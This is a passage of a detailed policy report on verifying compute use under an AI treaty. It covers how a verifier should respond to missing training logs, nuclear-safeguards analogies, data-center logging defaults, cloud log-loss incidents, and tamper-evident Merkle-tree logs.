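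A prosecutor has to prove both the act and the intent beyond a reasonable doubt. The model jury instruction in the Ninth Circuit's *Obstruction of Justice* covers both actual and contemplated investigations. Under a similar law, an engineer who wiped a training log a week before an expected inspection could therefore be guilty even if no inspector had yet asked for the log, but one whose cleanup script deleted it by mistake would not be.

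With this crime added, a compute log would have three levels of penalty:

- Losing a required record brings a fine, whatever the cause.
- Failing to supervise the people and systems that should have kept it brings a larger fine.
- Destroying it to mislead the verifier is a crime for the individuals involved.

Criminal penalties could deter people whom a fine on the company would not reach. An engineer who risks prison has good reason to refuse an order to delete logs, or to report it. But such cases are hard to prove, and prosecutors seem to bring few of them. TRAC, a research center that compiles federal court data, lists 12 prosecutions under the same statute for fiscal 2025, with data through March 2025.

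The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the log would have revealed a forbidden run. In practice, though, the question of secret training comes up here too, because the best evidence that someone meant to obstruct an inspection is often that they had something to hide.

### When a fine becomes a price

A violator may choose to delete the log and pay the fine if the fine is smaller than the penalty that the log would have brought. The compute for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs roughly $560,000 if an H100 costs $2 an hour. JPMorgan's $125 million fine is more than 200 times as much, but a company that expected a forbidden model to earn it billions could treat even such a fine as a business expense.

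Credit for self-reporting makes this worse. A violator who deletes a log knows before anyone else that it is missing and can immediately report a "storage failure". The firm that self-reported in January 2025 paid $600,000, about the cost of the compute for the forbidden run, and the one that self-reported in September 2024 paid nothing. An AI agreement could reserve the credit for operators who also supply independent evidence of what the chips were doing, such as readings from the verifier's own power meter. Many honest operators could do this, but a violator would find it much harder.

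The agreement could also scale the fine with the amount of computing the gap could have hidden. The fine would then be small for ten lost minutes on a small cluster and very large for 28 lost hours on 10,000 H100s, and no one would have to allege a forbidden run. But a fine large enough to deter a government from hiding such a run would be absurd for a failed disk, and the verifier would have to charge the same amount in both cases unless it could prove intent.

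The third view also requires the verifier to ignore evidence. If the fines work and honest operators lose very few records, a gap becomes strong evidence of a breach. In the earlier example, the probability of a breach given a gap was 92 percent. The verifier would still have to collect the fine and close the case, even though the operator is very probably guilty. The fine is a good idea, but the ban on inferring anything more is much harder to defend.

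### Penalties that work on a state

A treaty body usually can't fine a state. The IAEA, for example, can report a country to the UN Security Council, cut off technical assistance and suspend its membership rights, but it can't impose a fine. The European Union is an exception. In 2021 its Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €500,000 a day for continuing to mine coal at Turów, near the Czech border. Poland refused to pay, so the European Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland. An AI verifier would have no money to deduct a fine from unless each state paid a deposit when it joined.

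National law could impose the fines instead, but like a presumption in national law, they would work only against private companies acting on their own. If the government owns the data center, the fine moves public money from one account to another.

Closer supervision is a more promising penalty for states. Apex went to court over the conditions that brought extra supervision, which suggests that firms can strongly dislike oversight. If an operator lost records, the treaty could require a year of more frequent inspections, additional power meters, and hourly checkpoints instead of daily ones. An honest operator with bad backups would lose some time and secrecy but would not be accused of secret training. A violator couldn't escape the penalty by paying, and the extra checks would make a second attempt harder to hide. The government could still refuse to admit the inspectors, but it would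 have to refuse openly, which a government cheating in secret wants to avoid.

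## Fourth view: treat the gap as a reason to investigate

Closer supervision can also come before anyone decides on a penalty. The fourth view holds that a missing record obliges the verifier to investigate further before anyone draws conclusions about secret training.

A gap alone rarely shows whether an operator is a violator. In the earlier example, 12 of the 41 operators that left a gap were violators, so an operator with a gap had about a 29 percent chance of being one. That is too high to ignore but too low to justify serious action. Suppose the verifier investigates all 41 and clears 90 percent of the honest operators but only 10 percent of the violators (the figures are invented). An operator that it clears then has about a 4 percent chance of being a violator, and one that it doesn't clear has about a 79 percent chance.

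Asking first is also safer for the agreement. A government that asks about a missing log can drop the matter if it gets a good answer, but one that has already announced a breach has to withdraw the accusation publicly.

The history of nuclear verification gives this approach some support. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest verification systems, in which inspectors check declared items and can follow up suspicions. An older IAEA system focused on declared plants and repeatedly missed secret ones. Inspectors now investigate suspect sites much more often in countries whose agreements make it politically easier to do so. This record leaves out any violations that were never discovered.

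### Five steps after three lost days

Baker and colleagues describe five increasingly forceful responses to ambiguous findings. Suppose 72 hours of scheduler logs are missing for a cluster of 10,000 H100s. The cluster could have performed 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, more than twice the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty.

The verifier would start by asking the operator to clarify what failed, when the staff noticed, which jobs they think were running and whether anyone has a copy of the records. This takes almost no effort and may be enough if the operator finds a backup. MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

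If the answer is unconvincing, the verifier opens a focused investigation of that cluster and those three days. It studies the power readings, re-runs far more of the stored work than usual and interviews the engineers who were on duty. Large AI projects involve hundreds of people, and Baker and colleagues say the staff who manage a cluster are among those likely to know about its undeclared uses. They suggest holding the interviews in a building the verifier has secured and making every visit the same length, so that the operator can't tell who talked. A small, loyal group might still keep the secret. The investigation would also be expensive for honest operators, which Baker and colleagues count as an advantage because it gives those operators a reason to keep better records.

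The next step is more intrusive inspection. A routine check might show the verifier only whether the operator passed. The operator could agree to release more, such as the amount of unexplained computation for each hour of the gap. The two sides could also let more people examine the operator's declarations, beginning with its own employees and ending with the verifier's experts, who would read the operator's code. Those experts would probably start with the jobs that ran just before and after the gap, to see whether one had continued through it. The operator would be giving up real secrets, since even a few kilobytes of output can reveal an algorithm.

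In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its clusters as a precaution during the investigation. At $2 an hour per chip, idling 10,000 H100s costs $480,000 a day. The pause would stop any forbidden run still under way on those chips, but it couldn't undo one that had already finished.

The last step is to impose or threaten a partial penalty, aimed at a violator that hides one large violation behind several ambiguous incidents. In an earlier example, a forbidden model was worth 10 to a government, which would lose 50 if found in breach. If the verifier still thinks a breach is 29 percent likely and imposes 29 percent of the penalty, the violator loses 14.5, which is more than it gained, but an honest operator in the same position loses 14.5 too.

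*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the design of such a ladder as an open question. It suggests going through the logs as a more reliable second check, but that won't help much when the logs are missing.

### How nuclear plants account for missing material

Nuclear inspectors have investigated incomplete accounts for decades. Plant operators keep the records and states report them to the IAEA. According to *Revisiting the Practices and Technical Objective of Safeguards*, most of the agency's verification work is comparing these records and reports with the material in the plant.

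The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (starting stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock.

The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. Suppose a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, adds 800 and ships out 790. Its book inventory is 110 kilograms. If the plant measures only 102, its MUF is 8 kilograms.

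Whether that is alarming depends on how accurately the plant can measure its plutonium. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 percent (one standard deviation) at plutonium reprocessing plants. On 800 kilograms that is 8 kilograms, so a plant could easily show this difference when nothing had been stolen, and an inspector who treated every such difference as theft would often make false accusations. But 8 kilograms is also roughly what the IAEA thinks a state needs for a first bomb, so an inspector who ignored all such differences could miss the theft of enough plutonium to build one.

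Material in countable form, such as sealed fuel rods, has no such margin. Its MUF should be zero, and the IAEA investigates any other result.

American rules set a fixed threshold for investigating a gap. eCFR's *Nuclear material control and accounting for strategic special nuclear material* requires plants that handle material usable in bombs to measure their stock, normally at least every six months. They must investigate any difference that exceeds both three standard errors and a minimum weight, which is 200 grams for plutonium. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, chance alone would produce a difference of more than three standard errors in fewer than 3 inventories out of 1,000.

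When a plant's accounting records are unreliable, it can measure everything again. Baker and colleagues quote IAEA guidance that describes re-establishing a physical inventory as "time consuming and costly". Staff may have to stop production, empty equipment, and weigh and sample the material. But the plutonium is still there to measure. If the last verified inventory and the shipping records survive somewhere else, inspectors can work out how much there should be and check whether any is missing.

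### Why nobody can measure past computation again

If inspectors lose the inventory list for AI chips, they can walk through the building and count the chips again, as they could with sealed fuel rods. They can't reconstruct past computing time this way, because counting 10,000 chips on Thursday doesn't show what those chips did on Monday.

Scher and Thiergart note that a verifier can confirm a past workload by running it again. This requires a record of the workload, and it shows only that the declared work produces the declared result. The operator might have done that work on another day, or faster than it claimed.

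So the verifier has to take its second measurement at the same time as the first. Baker and colleagues suggest counting chip-hours with an electricity meter on each server's power supply. Network taps could also show that answers to customers left the building during the gap, which would place the declared work in those three days.

A fingerprint of model weights that matched no declared model would be much stronger evidence than the gap. Suppose each chip saves a fingerprint at random moments, on average every ten days, as in Shavit's example. To fit 10²⁴ FLOP into the three lost days, the operator would have needed about 3,900 of its H100s for the whole time, or all 10,000 for 28 hours. Either way, about one in ten of the 10,000 chips would have saved a fingerprint of the forbidden model, and inspectors who examined 30 chips at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least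 one.

All of these traces have to exist before anything goes wrong. A nuclear plant with poor records can improve its measurements afterwards, but a data center that had no independent meters during the gap can never recover readings for that period. If a fire destroys the meters and chips along with the logs, the investigation may establish nothing, including whether the fire was an accident.

### A place to ask questions

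Rival governments need somewhere to raise these questions without making a formal accusation. The United States and the Soviet Union used the Standing Consultative Commission for this, which the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty established. The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* describes it as a direct forum for clarifying compliance questions and situations that might be ambiguous.

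One early question was about new silos that American satellites had spotted at Soviet missile sites. The Soviets explained that the silos were launch control centers, and the Americans accepted this after further discussion and more intelligence. Three days of missing logs should be handled in much the same way, with engineers from both sides checking the failure report against any other surviving evidence. Krass, in a 1985 study quoted by Baker and colleagues, wanted such bodies to deal "promptly and objectively" with ambiguities, misunderstandings and technical violations.

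The commission worked in private. According to Hansard (1986), even the British government had no access to its records. Privacy makes it easier for a government to admit that its data center lost some logs, but the other members of a larger AI agreement would have to trust the two governments taking part in the talks.

But the commission could not force an answer. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* reports that the Reagan administration played down the commission's role between 1981 and 1985, and that press allegations of Soviet cheating made useful talks harder. The most serious dispute was over a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which the United States discovered in 1983. The Soviet government insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space and conceded only in 1989 that it broke the treaty.

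### Delay, and a clock to limit it

Six years would be far too long for AI, and even six days may be too long. Under MIRI's draft, the verifier can wait up to five days for an explanation, and the operator's government then has 24 hours to admit inspectors, so inspectors might not enter the data center for six days. In that time, any cluster with more than about 1,900 H100s could complete 10²⁴ FLOP at rated speed. The larger cluster could have done so in the three lost days alone.

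Inspectors would have more time to stop the largest runs. Training with 10²⁶ FLOP would take 100,000 H100s almost 12 days, so inspectors could arrive halfway through. Baker and colleagues had such cases in mind, since they deal with activities that use thousands of chips for several months. The ladder therefore suits an agreement with a high ceiling better than it suits MIRI's, where it would mostly uncover runs that had already finished.

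*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the IAEA's detection time should roughly match the time a state would need to turn diverted material into part of a weapon. The equivalent detection time for 100,000 H100s would be less than three hours. No diplomatic procedure is that fast, so clusters of that size would need inspectors and independent meters on site from the start.

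An operator can also stall, for example by saying that the engineer who knows the system is on leave or that its lawyers must review every file. The usual response is to set deadlines and make the next step automatic, as American nuclear plants already do. Each plant has an approved time for resolving an alarm, and if it misses that deadline, eCFR requires it to telephone the regulator, normally within 24 hours. If the estimated loss exceeds five formula kilograms (5 kilograms of uranium-235 or 2 of plutonium), the plant must suspend the related processing until it has finished its planned checks, though a continuous process may run for 24 hours while staff look for mistakes in the records. For discrepancies in routine reports, FindLaw's *Material status reports* sets a limit of 30 days.

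These rules impose the pause much earlier than Baker and colleagues do. Pausing a data center by switching off its chips is most useful while the logging system is still broken, because the operator could otherwise keep training unseen.

A timetable for the three lost days might look like this. The first two deadlines come from MIRI's draft and the others are invented.

| Time after the request | What the operator must provide | What follows automatically if it does not |
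|---|---|---|
| 36 hours | Acknowledgment, and proof that logging works again | The cluster is off until logging works |
| 5 days | An explanation and any surviving records | Focused investigation |
| 12 days | Stored work, meter access and staff for interviews | More intrusive inspection |
| 19 days | The code and detailed results that inspectors request | The cluster is off until the operator complies, with a partial penalty |

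The most important step in MIRI's draft, inspecting a suspected site, is not automatic. It needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data center. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection that one member requests goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a request is itself an accusation. Another provision in MIRI's draft could serve as the automatic step. If the draft's technical body decides that it can't verify what some chips are doing, the operator must switch them off.

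Deadlines help against an operator that refuses or delays, but not against one that answers every question on time and has no surviving evidence to offer. The verifier could watch such an operator more closely, but it would still have to decide whether to close the case, which more investigation can't settle.

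## What data centers record today and what they lose

A gap in the records is strong evidence of a breach only if honest operators rarely lose records. Data centers already log a great deal for purposes such as billing customers and finding faults. They keep some logs for an hour and others indefinitely, and the operator can usually change the period by editing one line of a settings file.

### Default settings

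Many AI clusters use a scheduler called Slurm. Others use Kubernetes, which runs programs in packages called containers and restarts them if they fail. Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) reads the sensors on the chips, and a separate monitoring program, often Prometheus, collects and stores the readings. Companies that rent chips from a cloud provider also get audit logs, which record who created a server or changed a setting. Researchers usually log the settings and progress of each training run in a program called an experiment tracker.

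The default settings in the table come from official documentation: SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf*, Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver* (version 1.35), Nvidia's *DCGM Exporter*, Prometheus' *Storage* and *Configuration*, Google Cloud's logging pages, and AWS's *How CloudTrail works*. Power meters, experiment trackers and checkpoints have no common default, so their rows describe usual practice.

| Source | Contents | Sampling interval | Default retention | Who can delete it |
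|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slurm job database | Jobs, server outages, total usage | Every job | Indefinite | Administrator |
| Kubernetes events | Notices that a container started or failed | Every event | 1 hour | Administrator |
| Kubernetes audit log | Requests to the cluster's control server | Every request | None, because it is off | Administrator |
| DCGM exporter | Chip power, energy, temperature, errors | 30 seconds | None, current values only | Nothing to delete |
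| Prometheus | Readings from DCGM and other programs | 1 minute | 15 days | Administrator |
| Google Cloud admin audit logs | Changes to servers and settings | Every change | 400 days | No customer |
| Other Google Cloud logs | Data access, messages from programs | Every entry | 30 days | Customer, by shortening retention |
| AWS event history | Changes to servers and settings | Every event | 90 days | No customer |
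| Utility meter | Electricity for the whole site | Often 15 or 30 minutes | Set by the utility | Utility |
| Building power meters | Electricity for a room or rack | Set by the site | Set by the site | Operator |
| Experiment tracker | Settings, progress, notes | Set by the training code | Until someone deletes the run | Research team |
| Checkpoints | Weights, often the optimizer state | Set by the training code | Set by the training code | Research team |

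Slurm's seemingly generous defaults for keeping records apply only if the operator has set up the optional job database. If the operator sets a purge time, Slurm permanently deletes old records unless the operator also turns on archiving. Slurm saves archives by default to /tmp, a folder that many Linux systems clear when they restart. *SlurmDB Archive settings?* (Edmon, 2022) lists Harvard's more careful settings, which move all Slurm records to a dedicated archive folder after six months.

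Even six months may be too short for a long training run. Slurm counts the retention period from the end of each job, and a run that restarts after every crash may consist of dozens of jobs, so the records of its first weeks expire before the rest. On clusters rented through Amazon's managed version of Slurm, job records last only as long as the cluster exists, according to AWS's *defaultPurgeTimeInDays*. A customer could train a model for a week, shut down the cluster and lose the records without deleting them individually.

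Kubernetes keeps much less. Its events expire after an hour, or three hours in Red Hat's version, OpenShift, although Red Hat's *Events older than 3 hr are not getting purged automatically in RHOCP4* describes a customer whose old events weren't being deleted. The entry for a finished job can stay in the cluster longer, but an administrator can delete it, and the audit log that would show who did so is off by default. Datadog's *Logs for API server audits should be retained for 30 days* advises keeping audit logs for a month, but the 116-day training run in the earlier example needed nearly eight months of retention.

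The chip readings are incomplete in other ways. DCGM's exporter refreshes them every 30 seconds, but Prometheus collects them only once a minute, so half the readings are lost when both programs use their default settings. The exporter also doesn't link its readings to Kubernetes jobs unless the operator turns that option on. Without it, a verifier could see that a chip was busy at 3 a.m. but not which job it was running. Some missing values look like data. In Nvidia's example, one chip's memory temperature is listed as 9,223,372,036,854,775,794, which is a code for a sensor the chip doesn't have.

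Keeping chip readings for longer than 15 days takes little storage. Prometheus uses one to two bytes per reading, so 20 measurements from each of 10,000 chips every 30 seconds would take up at most about 420 gigabytes a year. But the program stores them on a single machine and makes no second copy. If the files become corrupted and the operator has no backup, the last resort is to delete the damaged block of data, which loses all the readings for the period it covers.

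A block can span up to a tenth of the retention time or 31 days, whichever is shorter. The limit is 36 hours at the default setting and 31 days if the operator keeps a year of data. A duty that lengthened retention without requiring backups could therefore make accidental gaps much longer.

Cloud audit logs are harder to lose. Google Cloud keeps records of administrators' actions for 400 days and AWS keeps them for 90, and customers can't delete these records or shorten either period. But this protects the logs only from customers, and under an AI agreement the operator may be the cloud provider itself. The logs also leave out the computation, so they could show that a customer rented 1,000 chips for two weeks, but not what ran on them.

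An operator has the least control over the utility's electricity readings, because the utility keeps them for its own billing. But a 15-minute total for a whole site reveals little about one cluster. A thousand H100s draw at most about 0.7 megawatts, which would be hard to notice in a 100-megawatt data center where the cooling load changes with the weather. The utility also has no reading for any electricity the site generates itself with gas turbines.

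Experiment trackers and checkpoints come closest to a training transcript. Researchers use them to compare runs and to resume training after a crash, so they often contain the settings and random seeds that a verifier would need. How much survives depends on the training code. Hugging Face's training software keeps every checkpoint unless the user sets a limit, while PyTorch Lightning, another popular package, normally keeps only one.

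### Failed jobs with good records

Large training runs often fail, but a job can fail without losing its records. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Meta had planned 47 of them and traced most of the other 419 to hardware faults. It could count and classify the interruptions because it still had the records.

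Later studies describe the same pattern. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2025), Kokolis and colleagues at Meta used 11 months of data from two clusters. Jobs on 1,024 chips ran an average of 7.9 hours before a failure, and the team projected 1.8 hours for jobs on 16,384 chips. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reported in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) that a three-month job on 9,600 chips spent 97 percent of its time on productive training, despite frequent faults.

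Some organizations have also released their cluster records, known as traces. Hu and colleagues published six months of records from 2023 for two clusters with 4,704 A100 chips, along with *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024). The trace includes failed jobs, which made up about 40 percent of the total. The clusters used Slurm and took hardware readings every 15 seconds, four times as often as Prometheus does by default, so more frequent readings are practical on a working cluster.

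Handwritten records can help too. When Meta trained its OPT-175B model on 992 A100s, its engineers kept a logbook, which the company published in 2022. They restarted the run by hand at least 35 times because of hardware failures and cycled out more than 100 servers in two months. If such a cluster lost its job database, a verifier could compare the logbook with the surviving checkpoints to estimate when the run was active.

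Failures matter for compute accounting because they leave chips without useful work. Meta reported more than 90 percent effective training time for Llama 3. If the remainder was 10 percent, 16,384 H100s at their rated speed could have performed 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the lost time, more than seven times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. An honest operator therefore needs records of its crashes and repairs almost as much as records of its successful jobs. Slurm's database records server outages, but an operator can set a separate, shorter purge time for those records.

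### How cloud providers lose logs

Few public accounts describe record loss inside AI clusters, but cloud providers have described several losses of their customers' logs. The most detailed account comes from Cloudflare (2024), which carries web traffic and sends its customers about 4.5 trillion log entries a day. On 14 November 2024, Cloudflare lost about 55 percent of the entries it would normally have sent over roughly three and a half hours.

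The trouble began when a bug produced a blank configuration file, which the forwarding program treated as meaning that no customer wanted logs. Engineers reversed the change in under five minutes. But years earlier, when traffic was much lower, the company had added a safety feature that sent all customers' logs if the configuration was unavailable. The extra data created about 40 times the usual number of buffers, where logs wait before delivery. The buffering system had a protection against this kind of overload, but nobody had configured it. The system stopped responding, and the company had to restart it completely.

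A similar loss at Microsoft lasted much longer. Microsoft told customers that a bug in internal monitoring agents disrupted log uploads from 2 to 19 September 2024, according to a notice quoted by Business Insider. ChannelE2E's *Microsoft Customer Security Logs Misplaced Due to Vulnerability* reports that the disruption ended in early October and that the bug came from work on another logging fault. Affected services included Entra, which handles sign-ins, and Sentinel, which looks for attacks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Microsoft called the logs "partially incomplete" and stopped the problem by undoing a change to the service.

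Shorter notices describe more recent cases:

- Cloud.gov, a hosting service for US government agencies, first said that a logging fault on 15 December 2025 had lasted a few hours. Pingoru's *Cloud.gov incident* (2025) reproduces a correction four days later, which dated the start to 19 November. The notice describes delays of up to an hour and doesn't confirm any permanent loss.
- Lovable (2026), a service for building apps with AI, warned that some logs from about three hours on 20 February might be unavailable because of a provider's fault.
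- In the same month, Google Cloud's *Google Security Products Status Dashboard* (2026) reported that some log-collecting agents were dropping data. The repaired version tries again when the receiving server refuses an upload. Customers could recover what they had lost only if it still existed at the source.
- Firebase Hosting, a Google service for websites, was missing nearly seven days of logs in late March 2026. Pingoru's *Google incident · via Firebase* (2026) shows that engineers restored the logs within a day of the first notice, but perhaps not all the metrics.

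In most of these cases the fault lay between the machine that produced the log and the central store. A backup of the store would not have helped, because the entries never reached it. An operator can prevent this kind of loss by keeping each entry on the original machine until the central store confirms receipt. Kubernetes keeps events for only an hour by default, so some would be deleted before a three-hour fault in the log pipeline ended.

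The customers' programs can also keep running while their logs disappear, as Lovable's did, and an AI cluster could likewise keep training throughout the gap. In seven days, 10,000 H100s could complete almost six training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each, though they could not complete even one in three and a half hours.

In the Cloud.gov case, staff's first account of when the fault began was wrong by more than three weeks. An AI operator that has to explain a gap in its records within five days, as in MIRI's draft, may make a similar honest mistake.

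Some records reported as lost may still exist. In *can't lengthen my jobs log*, Abignail (2020) asked other Slurm users for help because a job database seemed to lose its records after about a day, despite a purge time of 12 months. The command in the message lists only the current day's jobs unless the user gives an earlier start date, so the records may well have still been in the database. Before counting a record as missing, a verifier should run the search itself or at least specify the exact command.

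### No public rate of loss

No public figure exists for how often AI clusters lose records by accident. The rates of 3, 1.2 and 0.1 percent in the earlier examples were invented, and neither the reliability studies nor the cloud incidents provide real ones. The reliability studies count failed jobs, not lost records. The cloud notices cover only losses that someone noticed and chose to announce, and they don't count the services that lost nothing. Researchers who release a trace normally choose a period with usable data, so traces don't reliably show how often whole days go missing.

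If Cloudflare's logs arrive at a steady rate and it lost no others that year, it lost about 0.02 percent of the year's entries in the November fault. But what a gap proves depends on how many operators have one, and this percentage doesn't measure that, because a company can lose very little data overall and still have a gap every year.

Measuring a low rate takes a lot of data. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.1 percent of clusters have a gap in a given month, a verifier would need to observe about 3,000 cluster-months without a gap. That is equivalent to observing 250 clusters for a year, and a single accidental gap would raise the number required. The clusters would also have to be similar in age.

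### What power and utilization data reveal

When job logs disappear, chip readings may survive because a different program stores them. The standard readings distinguish idle chips from busy ones fairly well. In an Nvidia example that uses a non-default list of measurements, a chip draws 410 watts while its tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, are active 93 percent of the time. The chip was doing heavy computation of the kind AI models need, but it could have been training a model or processing customers' long prompts. Writing out answers usually depends more on memory speed, so it tends to keep the tensor cores less busy.

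Training on many chips also has a rhythm. The chips compute, exchange their results and start the next step together. The length of a step follows from figures that Meta published for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and each step covered 16 million tokens on 16,384 chips running at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second:

(6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.6 × 10⁷) / (16,384 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6 seconds.

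Readings taken every 30 or 60 seconds are too far apart to follow a six-second cycle. A faster meter on the building might detect some of the cycle, because Meta found that a data center's power use could change by tens of megawatts when all the chips paused together. A utility's 15-minute totals would average out these swings.

Recent classification results are good but come from special equipment. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, the 2026 experiment described earlier, detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, though the true miss rate could still be as high as 1.6 percent (at 95 percent confidence). It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, so the true rate could be anywhere from one every hour and a half to one every two weeks. The experiment measured the current supplied to the chip, which none of the default records in the table contain,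 so classification from ordinary DCGM readings may not be as accurate.

A determined state would also try to disguise its training. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to classify such a state's work from power use alone. They consider it more feasible if the verifier gets temporary access to the operator's code, because the verifier could then record known examples of each type of work on the same machines. Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the related problem of predicting how efficiently a given job should run on a cluster and how much power it should use.

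When the readings themselves have a gap, the most useful measurement is a running total. DCGM reports the energy each chip has used since its driver software last loaded. If Prometheus fails for 28 hours, a verifier can subtract the last total before the gap from the first one after it. A chip that drew 80 watts on average would have used about 8 megajoules. The verifier can then put an upper limit on the hidden computation, as in the earlier example with 32,000 A100s. This doesn't work if the server restarts during the gap, and it relies on reporting software that the operator controls.

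### Longer retention or new records

For several kinds of records, a duty would mainly change how long operators keep them. Slurm already stores job records indefinitely, so an agreement could forbid purging them without an archive and require a copy that is kept after the cluster is shut down. Prometheus can keep years of chip readings with a longer retention setting and a backup. Companies can export cloud audit logs before they expire after 90 or 400 days. Research teams that already save hourly checkpoints would have to stop deleting them.

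Operators could keep other records by using features their software already has. They could turn on Kubernetes' audit log, send its events to permanent storage, link chip readings to jobs, and collect those readings every 15 seconds instead of every minute. None of this requires new hardware, but the records start only when the operator changes the settings. An operator that had auditing off last year can't produce an audit log for that year, and a verifier shouldn't treat its absence as a gap.

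Operators would have to start recording most of the evidence that they would find hardest to fake. Ordinary data centers don't save fingerprints of weights from chip memory, send hashes of their records to an outside body or give a foreign verifier its own power meters and network taps. Experiment trackers contain parts of a training transcript, but few teams save the complete data order and software versions for every small run. Operators that promise customers zero data retention would have to start storing prompts they now discard.

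Many engineering teams already write reports on gaps in their records after a serious fault, as Cloudflare did. An agreement would also need reports on small faults, and reports from clusters that lost nothing. If 125 clusters reported every month, the verifier would have its 3,000 cluster-months after two years.

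## Can a log show that entries were removed or forged?

In many data centers, an administrator can delete a job record and leave no sign that it existed. Write-once storage rules forbid this, but a verifier still has to trust whoever runs the storage. A tamper-evident log requires less trust because anyone who kept a short number computed from the log before an entry was deleted or changed can detect the tampering, though the operator can still do it.

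### Hashes and chains

A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, the file's hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one character gives a completely different one. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible SHA-256 hashes, so nobody can find a second file with a given hash by trial and error.

A toy function makes the arithmetic easy to follow. It combines two numbers, a and b:

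h(a, b) = the last two digits of 3a + 7b.

For example, h(14, 52) is 6, because 42 + 364 = 406. The order matters, since h(52, 14) is 54.

Suppose eight job records have the hashes 14, 52, 87, 32, 65, 9, 78 and 43 (all invented). In a hash chain, a function h makes each link by combining the previous link with the next record's hash. Starting from 0, the first link is h(0, 14) = 98, the second is h(98, 52) = 58, and the rest are 83, 73, 74, 85, 1 and 4. If the operator removes record five, it has to compute the next link from the fourth link and record six, and the last three links become 82, 92 and 77. Anyone who wrote down the original final link, 4, can tell that the log has changed.

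Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed hash chains in 1991 as a way to date digital documents. A time-stamping service would link the hashes of all the documents it received, so that nobody could insert a backdated one later.

Checking one old record, however, means following the chain from that record to the end. Crosby and Wallach estimated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) that a chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that one event was in a log of 80 million events. Their own design needed 3 kilobytes because it arranged the hashes in a tree.

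### A tree of eight job records

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, combines the records' hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one number, the root, is left. The table applies the toy function to the eight job records.

| | Records 1 and 2 | Records 3 and 4 | Records 5 and 6 | Records 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of each record | 14, 52 | 87, 32 | 65, 9 | 78, 43 |
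| Hash of each pair | 6 | 85 | 58 | 35 |
| Hash of each group of four | 13 (records 1–4) | | 19 (records 5–8) | |
| Root | 72 | | | |

The best-known logs of this kind record the certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, define the root of a log with n records, for n greater than 1, as

root(n records) = SHA-256(1, root of the first k records, root of the rest),

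where k is the largest power of two smaller than n. A single record's hash is SHA-256(0, record). The leading 0 or 1 prevents an operator from passing off a pair of hashes as a record. The toy function leaves it out.

Suppose the verifier holds the root, 72, and asks for record five. The operator sends the record and three hashes: 9 for record six, 35 for records seven and eight, and 13 for the first four records. The verifier then works up the tree:

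1. It hashes the record and gets 65.
2. It adds record six: h(65, 9) = 58.
3. It adds records seven and eight: h(58, 35) = 19.
4. It adds the first four: h(13, 19) = 72.

The result matches the root, so record five was in the log when the operator committed to it. The verifier did not need to see the other seven records. Doubling the log's length adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of 80 million records needs at most 27 hashes.

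The operator later adds two records with the hashes 26 and 91. Their combined hash is h(26, 91) = 15, and the new root is h(72, 15) = 21. To prove that the ten-record log still begins with the original eight, the operator needs to send only the 15. The verifier combines it with the 72 it already holds and gets the new root, 21. This proof is unusually short because eight is a power of two. In an example from Laurie and colleagues, proving that a seven-record log extends a three-record one takes four hashes.

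### When record five disappears

Suppose the operator deletes record five from the eight-record log. It could then try to hide the deletion in several ways:

- It could close up the remaining seven records. The root would then be 79 instead of 72, and the log would be one entry short.
- It could put a false record in the empty place. If the false record's hash were 66, the root would be 35.
- It could delete the record but keep its hash, 65. The root would still be 72 and the proofs for the other records would still work, but the operator could not produce record five when asked.

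The last attempt gives the verifier the most information, because the verifier knows exactly which record is missing. An honest operator whose disk failed would be in the same position if the hashes survived on another machine.

With the toy function, the operator could write a false record and keep changing a comment in it until the hash was 65, which would take about a hundred tries. With SHA-256, finding a match this way would take too many tries to be feasible.

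An agreement will also allow the operator to delete some records, such as customers' prompts whose retention period is over. Crosby and Wallach describe a tree whose records carry labels, so that the operator can delete old records and prove that it deleted no others. In a compute log, each branch could carry the latest expiry date of the records under it. Once that date had passed, the operator could delete everything in the branch except its hash and date.

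None of this needs much computing power. Crosby and Wallach's prototype logged 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, which should be plenty for a job scheduler. Operators would not have to write the software from scratch. An existing program, Trillian, builds a log from a Merkle tree, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains.

### Who keeps the roots

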